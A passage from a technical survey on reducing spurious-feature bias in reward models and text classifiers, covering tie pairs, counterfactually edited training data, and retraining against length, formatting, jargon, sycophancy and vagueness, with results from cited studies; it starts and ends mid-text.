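They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined quality. Seven other details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, did not affect quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the 5,000 training pairs. Ties were pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. In the "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive values on all seven details and the other had the least attractive. In the "non-informative" ties, the details still varied with quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. With either kind, ties made up 30% of the enlarged training set (accuracy in %).

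| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |

The models with ties were trained on more data, but this can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie under reversed correlations, because the two sets of ties were the same size. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, and raising their share to 50% added only another 11 points.

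With informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. Shrinkage alone does not explain this, because a model that had only stopped using the seven details should do equally well on both test sets. The sets may have differed in difficulty, or the model may have learned to slightly prefer hotels with unattractive details, which would help it only when the correlation was reversed.

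These experiments test a mechanism, not a finished method. The researchers knew the true quality of every hotel and which details were spurious, and they designed the ties to target exactly those details. No one has equivalent information for chatbot responses.

### Choosing which ties to use

Ties differ a lot in how much they help. In *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, Moya and colleagues work out what a single tie does. If m is the gap between the scores that the trained model gives to the two responses, and d is the difference in their spurious features, then the gradient of the tie's loss, averaged over both possible labels, is

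(β/2) tanh(m/2) d.

The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1 for large values. So a tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and otherwise its push grows with the gap between the scores, up to a limit. Because the causal weights readjust after each change, some ties increase spurious reliance instead of reducing it, depending on the direction of the push.

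Calculating this influence exactly requires knowing the spurious features and the curvature of the loss. Moya and colleagues therefore propose the simpler rule of ranking the ties by the size of the gap and keeping those with the largest. If the spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same shape as in the ordinary data, the expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the gap, so a tie with a gap of 2 has about twelve times the expected influence of one with a gap of 0.5. To apply the rule, a developer trains a model on ordinary pairs, uses it to score a pool of ties, selects the ties with the largest gaps and then trains a new model from the original starting point on both sets.

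In the linear setting, 100 ties selected in this way worked as well as about 300 random ones. For language models, Moya and colleagues built a harder hotel task and a second task in which safe responses usually contained more copies of an emoji than unsafe ones. Each had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. The results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in % accuracy, are these:

| Test | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
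|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7 | 92.9 | 95.8 |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5 | 81.3 | 84.0 |

Without ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5% under reversal and 73.4% with the correlation removed. This time the hotels' relevant details were identical across the tests, and accuracy was never higher under reversal than under removal. This is better evidence than the original experiment gave that ties remove a shortcut instead of reversing it. Selected ties also did better than random ones in a single run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a larger model from another family, which scored 62.6% on hotels under reversal with 500 selected ties and 27.2% with 500 random ones.

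Removing a shortcut lowers accuracy on data where the shortcut works. On emoji data like the training set, accuracy fell from 96.1% without ties to 92.6% with the full pool, but it did not fall on hotel data.

Continuing to train an existing model with ties worked better than training a new one when there were few ties, but worse when there were many. With 100 selected ties, continued training reached 67.3% on reversed hotels, compared with 55.9% for a new model. With all 2,000, it reached 80.2%, compared with 95.3%. Moya and colleagues also measured the average squared score gap on held-out ties, which should be near zero if the model ignores the spurious details. With the full pool, this gap fell from 27.4 to 0.5 in the new model but rose to 32.8 after continued training. Accuracy had improved in both cases, so better accuracy on a shifted test does not prove that a model has stopped using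 the feature.

The selection rule could do harm on natural data. The ties in these experiments were exact because a program changed only the spurious details or deleted only the emojis. If some "ties" in a pool contain a better and a worse response, a good reward model will correctly give them a large gap. Ranking by gap would then select these mislabeled pairs and train the model to ignore the difference in quality. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties. They also note that their theory doesn't cover the ties in *RRM*, which pair two responses written for other prompts, because such responses generally differ in more than spurious features.

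### What if the ties only look equal?

Tie training needs pairs of equally good responses, which someone has to identify. Critics object that labellers can only judge how good a response looks to them. If looking good is itself the spurious feature, responses labelled as ties may still differ in quality, and training on them won't fix the most important problem, which is that the reward model favours responses that look good.

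Defenders of the method largely accept this, but reply that tie training addresses models that generalise badly from sound labels, not labels that are wrong. It can still help with wrong labels if the ties are labelled more carefully than the ordinary preferences. Suppose ordinary preferences come from quick looks, which correlate with true quality at 0.8, and ties come from careful checks, which correlate at 0.95. Training on the ties then reduces the weight the model gives to features that impress only at a quick look, though it can't make the model more accurate than the careful checks.

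In the linear model, a labeller who treats one unit of extra length as worth 0.2 units of accuracy will call two responses equal when the longer one is slightly less accurate. Random labels on such ties push the weight on length towards 0.2 times the weight on accuracy, not towards zero. In the worked example, the ratio of the weight on length to the weight on accuracy starts at 0.25. Making half the data ties from this labeller lowers the ratio to 0.22, and the weight on length falls only from 0.133 to 0.119. If the labeller treated a unit of length as worth 0.5 units of accuracy, the same number of ties would raise the weight on length to 0.2. Ties help only if the judgements behind them are less biased than what the model has already learned, so asking the same people to declare ties in the same hurry would achieve little.

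Asking the labeller to pick a winner between two nearly equal responses would not avoid the problem. A small bias has the most influence on close calls, so the labeller would tend to pick the longer response. Random labels at least don't favour longer responses on average.

Controlled editing avoids part of the objection. A labeller who compares two independent responses has to weigh all their merits. If one response is a copy of the other with a sentence of filler added, the labeller only has to judge whether the filler changed the quality. This is much easier, and any error is likely to be smaller. The method depends on the edit changing only what the editor intended.

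## Experiments with text classifiers

Researchers first tried controlled editing on text classifiers, which label one text at a time. For example, an editor makes as few changes as possible to turn a negative film review into a positive one, and the classifier trains on both versions. The method first succeeded in these experiments, which also provide the best evidence of how it can fail.

### Revised film reviews and inference examples

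Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to revise IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label fit, while keeping the reviews coherent and changing nothing else. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating from 3 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes. The final dataset has the original and revised versions of 2,440 reviews, 1,707 of which are for training.

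The second task was natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised the premise alone and the hypothesis alone to fit each of the two other labels, so every original pair gained four revised ones. This expanded the training set from about 1,670 pairs to 8,300.

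The table gives accuracy (in %) on film reviews for a linear model that weighs individual words and for BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
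| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model did little better than guessing on the version of the reviews it was not trained on. A word like "horror" was correlated with negative labels in the original reviews and, because editors had no reason to remove it, with positive labels in the revised reviews. These correlations cancel in the combined data, and the model stops using the word. Doubling the number of original reviews did not have this effect. Combining the two versions lowered accuracy on original reviews by under 2 points.

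Models trained on revised reviews could do well on other revised reviews simply because they were trained on similar text, so texts from other sources are a fairer test. On these texts, BERT also did better when trained on the combined data than on the same number of original reviews. It scored 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter posts and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, training on the combined data gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

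On inference, BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs got 77.8% of ordinary test pairs right but only 44.6% of those with a revised premise. Trained on the same number of mixed pairs, it got 73.5% and 64.6%. Mixing the data also removed much of a known shortcut, which is predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. A network that saw only the hypothesis, and so should have had to guess, reached 60.2% after training on ordinary pairs but 44.0% after training on the mixture. Kaushik and colleagues did not test the inference models on text from other sources.

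Two workers revised each film review and often changed different words. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average, and by only 16.2% in the longest reviews. Evidently, the label of most reviews can be flipped in several ways, and any one edit changes only some of the words that determine it.

### A linear account and a test with noise

In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, modelled the effect with three equations. A hidden factor z influences both a causal feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only x₁ influences the label y:

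x₁ = bz + noise, x₂ = cz + noise, y = ax₁ + noise.

Linear regression on x₁ and x₂ gives x₂ a weight of zero, however closely the two are correlated. This changes if the model measures x₁ with error, because x₂ then carries extra information about it. If a, b, c and all the noise variances are 1 and the measurement error has variance e, the weights are

weight on x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2e), weight on x₂ = e / (3 + 2e).

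With e = 1 the two values are 0.6 and 0.2, and with e = 3 they are equal. Moya and colleagues' theory of reward models has the same condition. A neural network trained on a limited number of reviews measures sentiment imperfectly. Editing helps because the editor sets x₁ directly and leaves x₂ alone, so x₂ no longer predicts the label, even if the model still measures x₁ badly.

The account also predicts what noise will do. Measurement error of variance 1 on x₂, added to the same error on x₁, lowers the weight on x₂ from 0.2 to 0.125 and raises the weight on x₁ slightly. So scrambling the spurious words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on the causal ones and hold up better on text from elsewhere, while scrambling the causal words should do the opposite. Kaushik, Setlur and their co-authors tested this by replacing either the words that editors had changed or all the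 other words with random ones. These are the changes in accuracy, in points:

| Model | Words replaced | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| Linear model | All others | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear model behaved as predicted. BERT did not improve on Yelp when the unedited words were scrambled, but its performance dropped less than half as much as when the edited words were scrambled. This difference is more striking because reviews contain far more unedited words than edited ones. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used a network's attention or gradients, instead of the edits, to choose the words.

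Human edits also worked better than edits from four automatic programs for reversing sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% after training with human edits, 80.0% with ordinary reviews alone and between 61.8% and 78.4% with the programs' edits. All this is good evidence that editors change words that keep their meaning across domains, but it doesn't show whether they change enough of them.

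### The same amount of ordinary data

Instead of paying for edited examples, a developer could buy more ordinary ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared the two options for inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the 8,300 mixed pairs, on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They tested each version on MNLI, a collection of inference examples from a wider range of texts.

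The mixed pairs did no better than the same number of ordinary ones. Both did better than the 1,700 originals, so the revised pairs did help. Huang and colleagues suggest that the mixed pairs had no advantage partly because they were less varied. They contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data, because a revised sentence repeats most of its original.

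Adding revised examples hurt performance on one test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing the right answer. Models trained on mixed pairs did worse on it than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone.

Edits could still be worthwhile if they were cheaper. In *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020), Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal had workers edit yes/no questions about a paragraph. On two of three test sets, edited questions were about as useful as the same number of new ones, and they were better value if an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question. The researchers estimated the actual costs at about $0.20 per edit and $0.60 per new question. But in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), annotators took 3 to 4 minutes per prompt whether they edited a text or wrote one from scratch, so the saving depends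 on the task. Language models can now write edits, which makes their cost less important than what a model learns from training on them.

### Neglect of the features that editors leave alone

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza and the hypothesis is that two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editor changes only the verb, "two" appears once with each label, and the model can't distinguish it from an irrelevant word like "horror" in a film review.

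They formalize this in a toy model with robust features, which keep their relation to the label on new data, and spurious features, which may not. Ordinary training uses both. If the edits move every robust feature to its average value for the opposite label, training on the combined data gives the spurious features zero weight and the robust features their ideal weights. If the edits move only some of the robust features, the unedited ones also get zero weight.

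Partial editing therefore exchanges one error for another. Let the robust and spurious features carry equally strong signals, with unit variances, and let m be the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. On test data where the spurious features no longer relate to the label, the mean squared gaps between each model's predictions and the ideal model's are

ordinary data: 1/6

partly edited data: 1/2 − m / (1 + m).

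Editing makes the model worse when m is below 0.5. With m = 0.25 the error is 0.3, nearly double that of ordinary training, and with m = 0.8 it is 0.06. Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767 instead of 0.5 because their proof leaves out the correlation between edited and unedited robust features.

To look for this neglect in practice, they sorted the revised inference pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, then measured its accuracy (in %) on each type separately.

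| Training data (1,400 pairs) | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace a word | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace a phrase | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest kind of edit, reduced accuracy the least. When Joshi and He kept the number of examples fixed and added more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose.

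Training on edited examples does not always make a classifier neglect the features that the edits leave unchanged. On yes/no questions, edits that replaced single words improved accuracy on every type tested, but they made up only about 7% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary. A further experiment on inference suggests that this proportion matters, because ordinary examples keep the unedited features useful. When insertions made up 10% of 7,000 examples, accuracy on negation was 77.3%, the same as without them.

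Edits can also strengthen a misleading correlation that is already in the data. Workers often created contradictions by adding "not" or "no", which were already more common in contradictions in the original pairs, so the revised data made the imbalance larger. On test pairs where a negation word appears without a contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% with revised data and 57.5% with ordinary data. This probably explains the harm that Huang and colleagues saw.

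*Competency Problems* (2021) derives that, under strong assumptions of independence, edited examples contain no single-word cues if changing any given feature flips the label about half the time. Expert edits of yes/no questions came close to this, with a median flip rate of 0.43 per word, and almost all single-word cues disappeared from the edited questions. Edits of film reviews always flipped the label, and the edited reviews had as many single-word cues as the originals. The rule implies that editors should also make changes that keep the label the same, which are the classifier's counterpart of tie pairs.

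### Repairs and where the dispute stands

Later work mostly accepts the diagnosis and tries to fix either the training or the edits. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, call the neglect "myopia" and confirm that edited data does not always beat the same amount of ordinary data. They add two penalties to the loss, one that favours features that predict the label in both the original and the combined data, and one that keeps a pair's representations similar in the parts that do not affect the label. With human edits, the penalties raised RoBERTa's average accuracy on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%.

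*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a contrastive loss, which pulls texts with the same label together in the model's internal representation and pushes texts with different labels apart. A text and its edited copy differ only in the edit, but other texts in the batch differ in many ways, so the model has to use more features to separate them. The method did better than the alternatives on three of four outside test sets for both sentiment and inference, though the gains were often small.

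Changing the edits may help more. In *DISCO* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues had GPT-3 fill in blanks in premises and used a strong inference model to keep only the results that seemed to fit the new label. Human judges found that 83% did fit, about the same as for the crowd workers' edits, and the wording was far more varied. RoBERTa trained only on the resulting 75,000 examples beat RoBERTa trained on all 549,000 ordinary ones on eight of ten tests. This answers the objection about quantity, but it doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because the training data also reflected a stronger model's judgement and the original examples were chosen for being ambiguous.

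*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compares training sets of equal size for classifiers of sexism and hate speech. Classifiers trained partly on human edits did worse on test data from the original source but better on almost all data from elsewhere. Edits by ChatGPT came second. Two weaker generators helped little, largely because their edits often failed to change the label. For example, one changed "female engineering teachers" to "female managers teachers" in a sexist sentence, which left it sexist and made it ungrammatical.

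In question answering, *CATfOOD* (2023) reports that varied model-written edits beat every baseline on five of six outside datasets. More recent methods depart further from the original method. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) edits the phrases most closely tied to one label. *SALAD* (2025) combines model-written edits with a contrastive loss, and *CoBA* (2025) replaces minimal changes with broader rewriting that targets several biases at once.

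The remaining dispute is about when editing works. Human-edited examples worked better than the same amount of ordinary data for classifying sentiment and hate speech, where a fairly small set of words tends to determine the label. They did not work better for natural language inference, where almost any word can determine the label but editors changed only a few kinds of words. More varied edits improve results on inference, though the best results come with help from stronger models.

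### From labels to preferences

These findings carry over to reward models only in part, because a classifier scores each text against a label while a reward model learns from the difference between two scores. Let a be what the edited words contribute to a classifier's score for the original text, and b what everything else contributes. Suppose the edit reverses a and leaves b unchanged. The classifier's loss on the two texts is then

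−log σ(a + b) − log σ(a − b).

For any given a, this is smallest when b is zero. The pair rewards attention to the edited words and at the same time pushes the contribution of everything else towards zero, whether that is the word "horror" or the number of children. If a reward model gets the same two texts as a quality pair, b cancels and the loss is

−log σ(2a).

Quality pairs therefore lack both the main benefit and the main harm of a classifier's edited pairs. The success with film reviews is no evidence that quality pairs will fix length bias, but these pairs also don't directly teach the model to ignore other quality attributes. If the second feature in the earlier worked example is relevance instead of length, replacing half of the ordinary pairs with accuracy pairs lowers the weight on relevance from 0.133 to 0.114, whereas a classifier trained only on edited pairs would give relevance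 no weight. A real reward model could neglect relevance more than this example suggests, because a neural network can change how it represents relevance while it learns about accuracy.

Tie pairs produce the same push towards zero, but only for features that differ between the two responses. This gives a developer more control than the editors of film reviews had.

Narrow editing remains a problem for quality pairs. If most factual errors are made by adding "not", a reward model can learn to penalise that word instead of the errors. Varying the errors reduces this risk, as does including correct responses that contain "not".

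Traces of editing are a bigger problem for a reward model than for a classifier. BERT could tell revised film reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sentiment classifiers could not use these traces as a shortcut, because revised reviews were positive as often as negative. Preference pairs for quality, however, often consist of a good response and a damaged copy. In such pairs the edited response is always the rejected one, so any trace of editing predicts the label. Including pairs in which the edit repairs a bad response would break this correlation.

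## Training experiments that target length, formatting and other named features

Researchers who retrain reward models usually name the feature they want to remove, such as length, and build pairs around it. In the two most detailed experiments, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on opposed pairs for five features, and Kim and colleagues trained on pairs of roughly equal length, only some of which were minimal.

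### Five features and human preferences

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that language models tend to overuse:

- length, or more words for the same content;
- structure, mainly lists in place of prose;
- jargon, or technical terms that the question doesn't call for;
- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user and validating their views;
- vagueness, or many general claims in place of a few specific ones.

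For each feature, GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs of answers in which one version has more of the feature. Both versions are rewrites, so traces of rewriting should not reveal which is which. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The sycophancy questions state an opinion that the answer can agree with, and the vagueness questions are about research on language processing.

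Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Paid participants judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those required expertise. This is a weakness, since they knew what the experiment was meant to show.

They then calculated two rates for each reward model:

- skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher;
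- miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions.

The ideal skew is the rate at which people prefer the feature. The ideal miscalibration is zero, and random guessing would give about 50%.

The experiment covered four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. Their average miscalibration was 39.4%, and it was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Bharadwaj and colleagues nevertheless cite the 89.5% figure as a sign of significant skew. The reward models chose the sycophantic version less often than people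 did.

### Do the training labels explain the bias?

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how closely preferences followed the difference in each feature. On the edited pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but the opposite signs matter more, because they show that the models tended to favour features that people slightly disfavoured.

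They repeated the calculation for the human labels on 2,500 training pairs. Annotators favoured lists and, more weakly, jargon. When only one response contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations were about the same as on the edited pairs, where people usually chose the shorter version. The training labels could therefore explain the models' preference for jargon, but not their preference for longer responses.

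*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) contains similar evidence about the same dataset. Including the prompt, chosen responses average 623 tokens and rejected ones 707. Yet when an ordinary reward model was trained on this data, its scores on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.53 with length. A few very long rejected responses could distort the averages. If they don't, the preference for length must have another source, perhaps the underlying language model, and balancing the labels by length would not remove it.

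### Retraining on opposed pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o build opposed pairs by adding the feature to the rejected response of an existing pair. They then continued training the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, and added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and jargon. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

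Such pairs are not minimal, and the other differences between their responses can weaken what the model learns about the targeted feature. Suppose that a reward model scores the chosen response 3 points higher for content but gives the rejected one a 1-point bonus for jargon. The model already assigns a probability of 88% to the correct ranking, so the push against jargon is only 0.12. If the rejected response with and without jargon were instead labeled a tie, the same bonus would produce an average push of 0.23.

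The table shows the effect of retraining on each feature, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

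Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The average gap between the models' skew and the human rate halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, nearly as much as with separate training, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

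The large gains on vagueness and jargon may be smaller on text from other sources, because GPT-4o wrote both the training edits and the test edits from the same set of rewriting instructions. The reward models may have learned to recognise only the kind of jargon GPT-4o writes.

### Was it overcorrection?

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the worse results for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. The reward models already ranked structured responses higher about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often, so training against these features moved the models' rankings further from human preferences. The linear theory predicts this risk for opposed pairs.

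Their published figures allow a closer test. A reward model can disagree with people in two ways: it can prefer the version with the feature when they do not, or reject that version when they prefer it. Miscalibration is the sum of these two error rates, and the model's skew minus the human rate is the first minus the second. The human judgements were the same before and after retraining, so

change in errors for the feature = (change in miscalibration + change in skew) / 2

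change in errors against the feature = (change in miscalibration − change in skew) / 2.

This gives the following changes, in percentage points:

| Feature | Errors for the feature | Errors against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −26.3 | +3.6 |
| Jargon | −21.4 | +4.4 |
| Length | −9.3 | +5.9 |
| Sycophancy | −2.1 | +5.9 |
| Structure | −2.7 | +7.4 |

For every feature, the retrained models rejected more answers that people had preferred. This loss was small compared with the benefit for vagueness and jargon, but for length it cancelled almost two thirds of the benefit, even though the models still preferred longer answers more often than people did. Reducing a bias can therefore make a reward model less accurate on the cases where people like the feature, even if the model still favors that feature too much on average.

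Structure fits the explanation well. Targeting it was a mistake, because the models already preferred it at the same rate as people did. The 12.6% of errors must therefore have split about evenly between favouring structure and favouring its absence, which left only about 6 points in favour of structure for retraining to remove. The training pairs also trained the models to score lists lower, although people preferred the structured version in almost nine out of ten test pairs.

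Overcorrection only partly explains the result for sycophancy. Retraining could have removed up to 20 points of error in favour of sycophancy but removed only 2. The models did not learn which agreeable answers people dislike. Sycophancy also had the fewest training pairs, and agreement is hard to add without changing what an answer claims.

These results are tentative because the intervals for the deteriorations on structure and sycophancy and for the small improvement on length all include zero. The intervals come from a formula for independent samples, although the same test pairs appear before and after retraining. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals and might show whether these changes are real.

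### Pairs of matched length

Kim and colleagues (AAAI, March 2026) studied length alone, on a much larger scale. They sorted responses into five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treated two responses in the same bin as equally long. This standard is loose, since two "short" responses can differ in length by a factor of two and the top bin runs from 377 to 5,220 tokens, though few responses are near the upper end.

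They took a collection of 699,000 preference pairs, selected those in which the preferred response fell in a longer length bin than the rejected one, and drew a random sample of 50,000. GPT-4o-mini then changed either the length or the content of the responses. It changed length by, for example, adding filler, repeating a point or summarising, and it changed content by removing details, replacing facts or shifting the focus. In one example about a musician's career, the fourth studio album becomes the fifth and one album title replaces another.

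Kim and colleagues used the rewrites with unchanged content to diagnose length bias. Suppose a model prefers a long response A to a short response B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to B's length, and if the model now prefers B, the preference has flipped. They made about nine such comparisons for each pair, changing the length of either A or B, and called the pair length-biased if more than half produced a flip. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47.4%) were biased. Most pairs flipped in almost all of their comparisons or almost none.

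The scorer in this step was OpenLLaMA-3B, which the paper elsewhere describes as an unaligned base model. If it had no preference training, the 47.4% is weak evidence about working reward models. A flip can also happen because the shortened answer lost content or reads badly.

The training set contains 412,286 pairs of two kinds:

| Kind of pair | Chosen | Rejected | Number before removing duplicates |
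|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped pair, typical case | The short response B | A rewritten to B's length | 198,778 |
| Content pair | The original response | Its copy with altered content and similar length | 213,699 |

In both kinds of pair, the two responses are matched for length. Kim and colleagues never train on a response paired with a longer copy of itself, so their data contain no tie pairs, although the abstract mentions pairs with similar content and different lengths. The flipped pairs aren't minimal either, because A and B are separate answers. The labels for the flipped pairs come from the scorer's changed preference. Many of these labels reverse the original ones, because the sample included only pairs in which the longer response had won.

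Kim and colleagues use the content pairs, which are the true minimal pairs in this experiment, as quality pairs. The labels on these pairs are not fully reliable, because the rewriting instructions require a different meaning rather than a worse answer. One kind of edit adds relevant examples. In the musician example, it adds two hit songs that the original left out, yet the training rule would label the original as better.

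### Less length bias, but accuracy near chance

Kim and colleagues trained three versions of their reward model. Two started from an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B, with all of its weights retrained in one and LoRA used in the other. The third started from the base language model. For comparison, they rebuilt ODIN, an earlier method that gives a reward model two outputs to separate length from quality.

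The test for length bias used Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a response at least two length bins shorter than the other. The table shows accuracy in %, averaged over three runs.

| Reward model | Shorter response preferred | RewardBench average | RewardBench 2, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 | 48.6 | 36.4 |
| All weights retrained | 49.3 | 50.6 | 46.1 |
| Retrained with LoRA | 24.8 | 49.7 | 36.1 |
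| Trained from the base model | 50.8 | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| ODIN | 46.3 | 49.6 | 30.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The original model strongly preferred longer responses, and full retraining removed this preference. But the retrained model was right only about half the time, both on these pairs and on RewardBench, which is no better than guessing. The first two columns therefore cannot show that the model learned to judge content.

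Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without compromising general performance. However, the original model's average on RewardBench was already low, and accuracy in individual categories changed substantially. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. On RewardBench 2, the paper gives the original model an average of 25.0%, but the mean of its five category scores is 29.3%. Full retraining produced an average of 27.6%, which is an improvement on the reported figure but a decline from the recalculated one.

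The improvement in factuality is more encouraging. Accuracy is well above guessing, and the three runs of the fully retrained model scored between 45.1% and 47.0%. Many of the content pairs replace facts with wrong ones, so training on them should help a reward model detect factual errors. This result bears more directly on true minimal pairs than any other in the two studies. However, the training set also included the flipped pairs, and Kim and colleagues did not test the two kinds separately, so the improvement may not come from the content pairs alone. On mathematics, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 24.4%.

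The fall in length bias is harder to explain. In the linear theory, pairs of equal length leave an existing length bias in place. The LoRA version did keep its length bias, but its other scores barely moved either, so it may have learned little. The version trained from the base model had no learned length bias to remove. With full retraining, the new data may have overwritten much of what the original reward model had learned, including its useful judgements about chat.

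Opposed pairs had a more direct effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues used LoRA with at most 1,000 edited pairs per feature and cut the preference for longer answers by 15 points. Kim and colleagues used LoRA with more than 400,000 length-matched pairs and found no change on their length test. The two studies used different reward models and tests, but the theory predicts this contrast.

Kim and colleagues also trained policies on the rewards with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared each policy's answers with those of Llama 2 7B Chat. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

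| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| PPO, original reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| PPO, corrected reward models | 30.7–32.6% | 36.1–37.2% | 1,072–1,118 |
| PPO, ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |

The corrected rewards roughly halved answer length, while the ordinary win rate rose slightly. The length-controlled advantage also held against two Llama 3 models (6.2% compared with 2.0%, and 12.5% compared with 7.1%). ODIN is a less useful comparison because Kim and colleagues trained its policy with different software and settings.

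These results are better than the reward models' accuracy would suggest. A reward that did not depend on length would not by itself halve the length of the answers. Either the corrected models penalised length on this policy's answers, or the shorter answers were better in ways that the benchmarks don't measure, perhaps because a small model starts to ramble in long answers.

### Formatting alone

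Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because bold text can be added or removed without changing any words. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes an experiment that deliberately created a formatting bias. The researchers took 71,600 ordinary preference pairs and added a small number in which the formatted response always won. About 500 of the added pairs (0.7% of the training data) contained a bold response and an identical plain one, and about 1,000 (1.4%) contained a list.

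| Training data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 49.0% | 52.5% |
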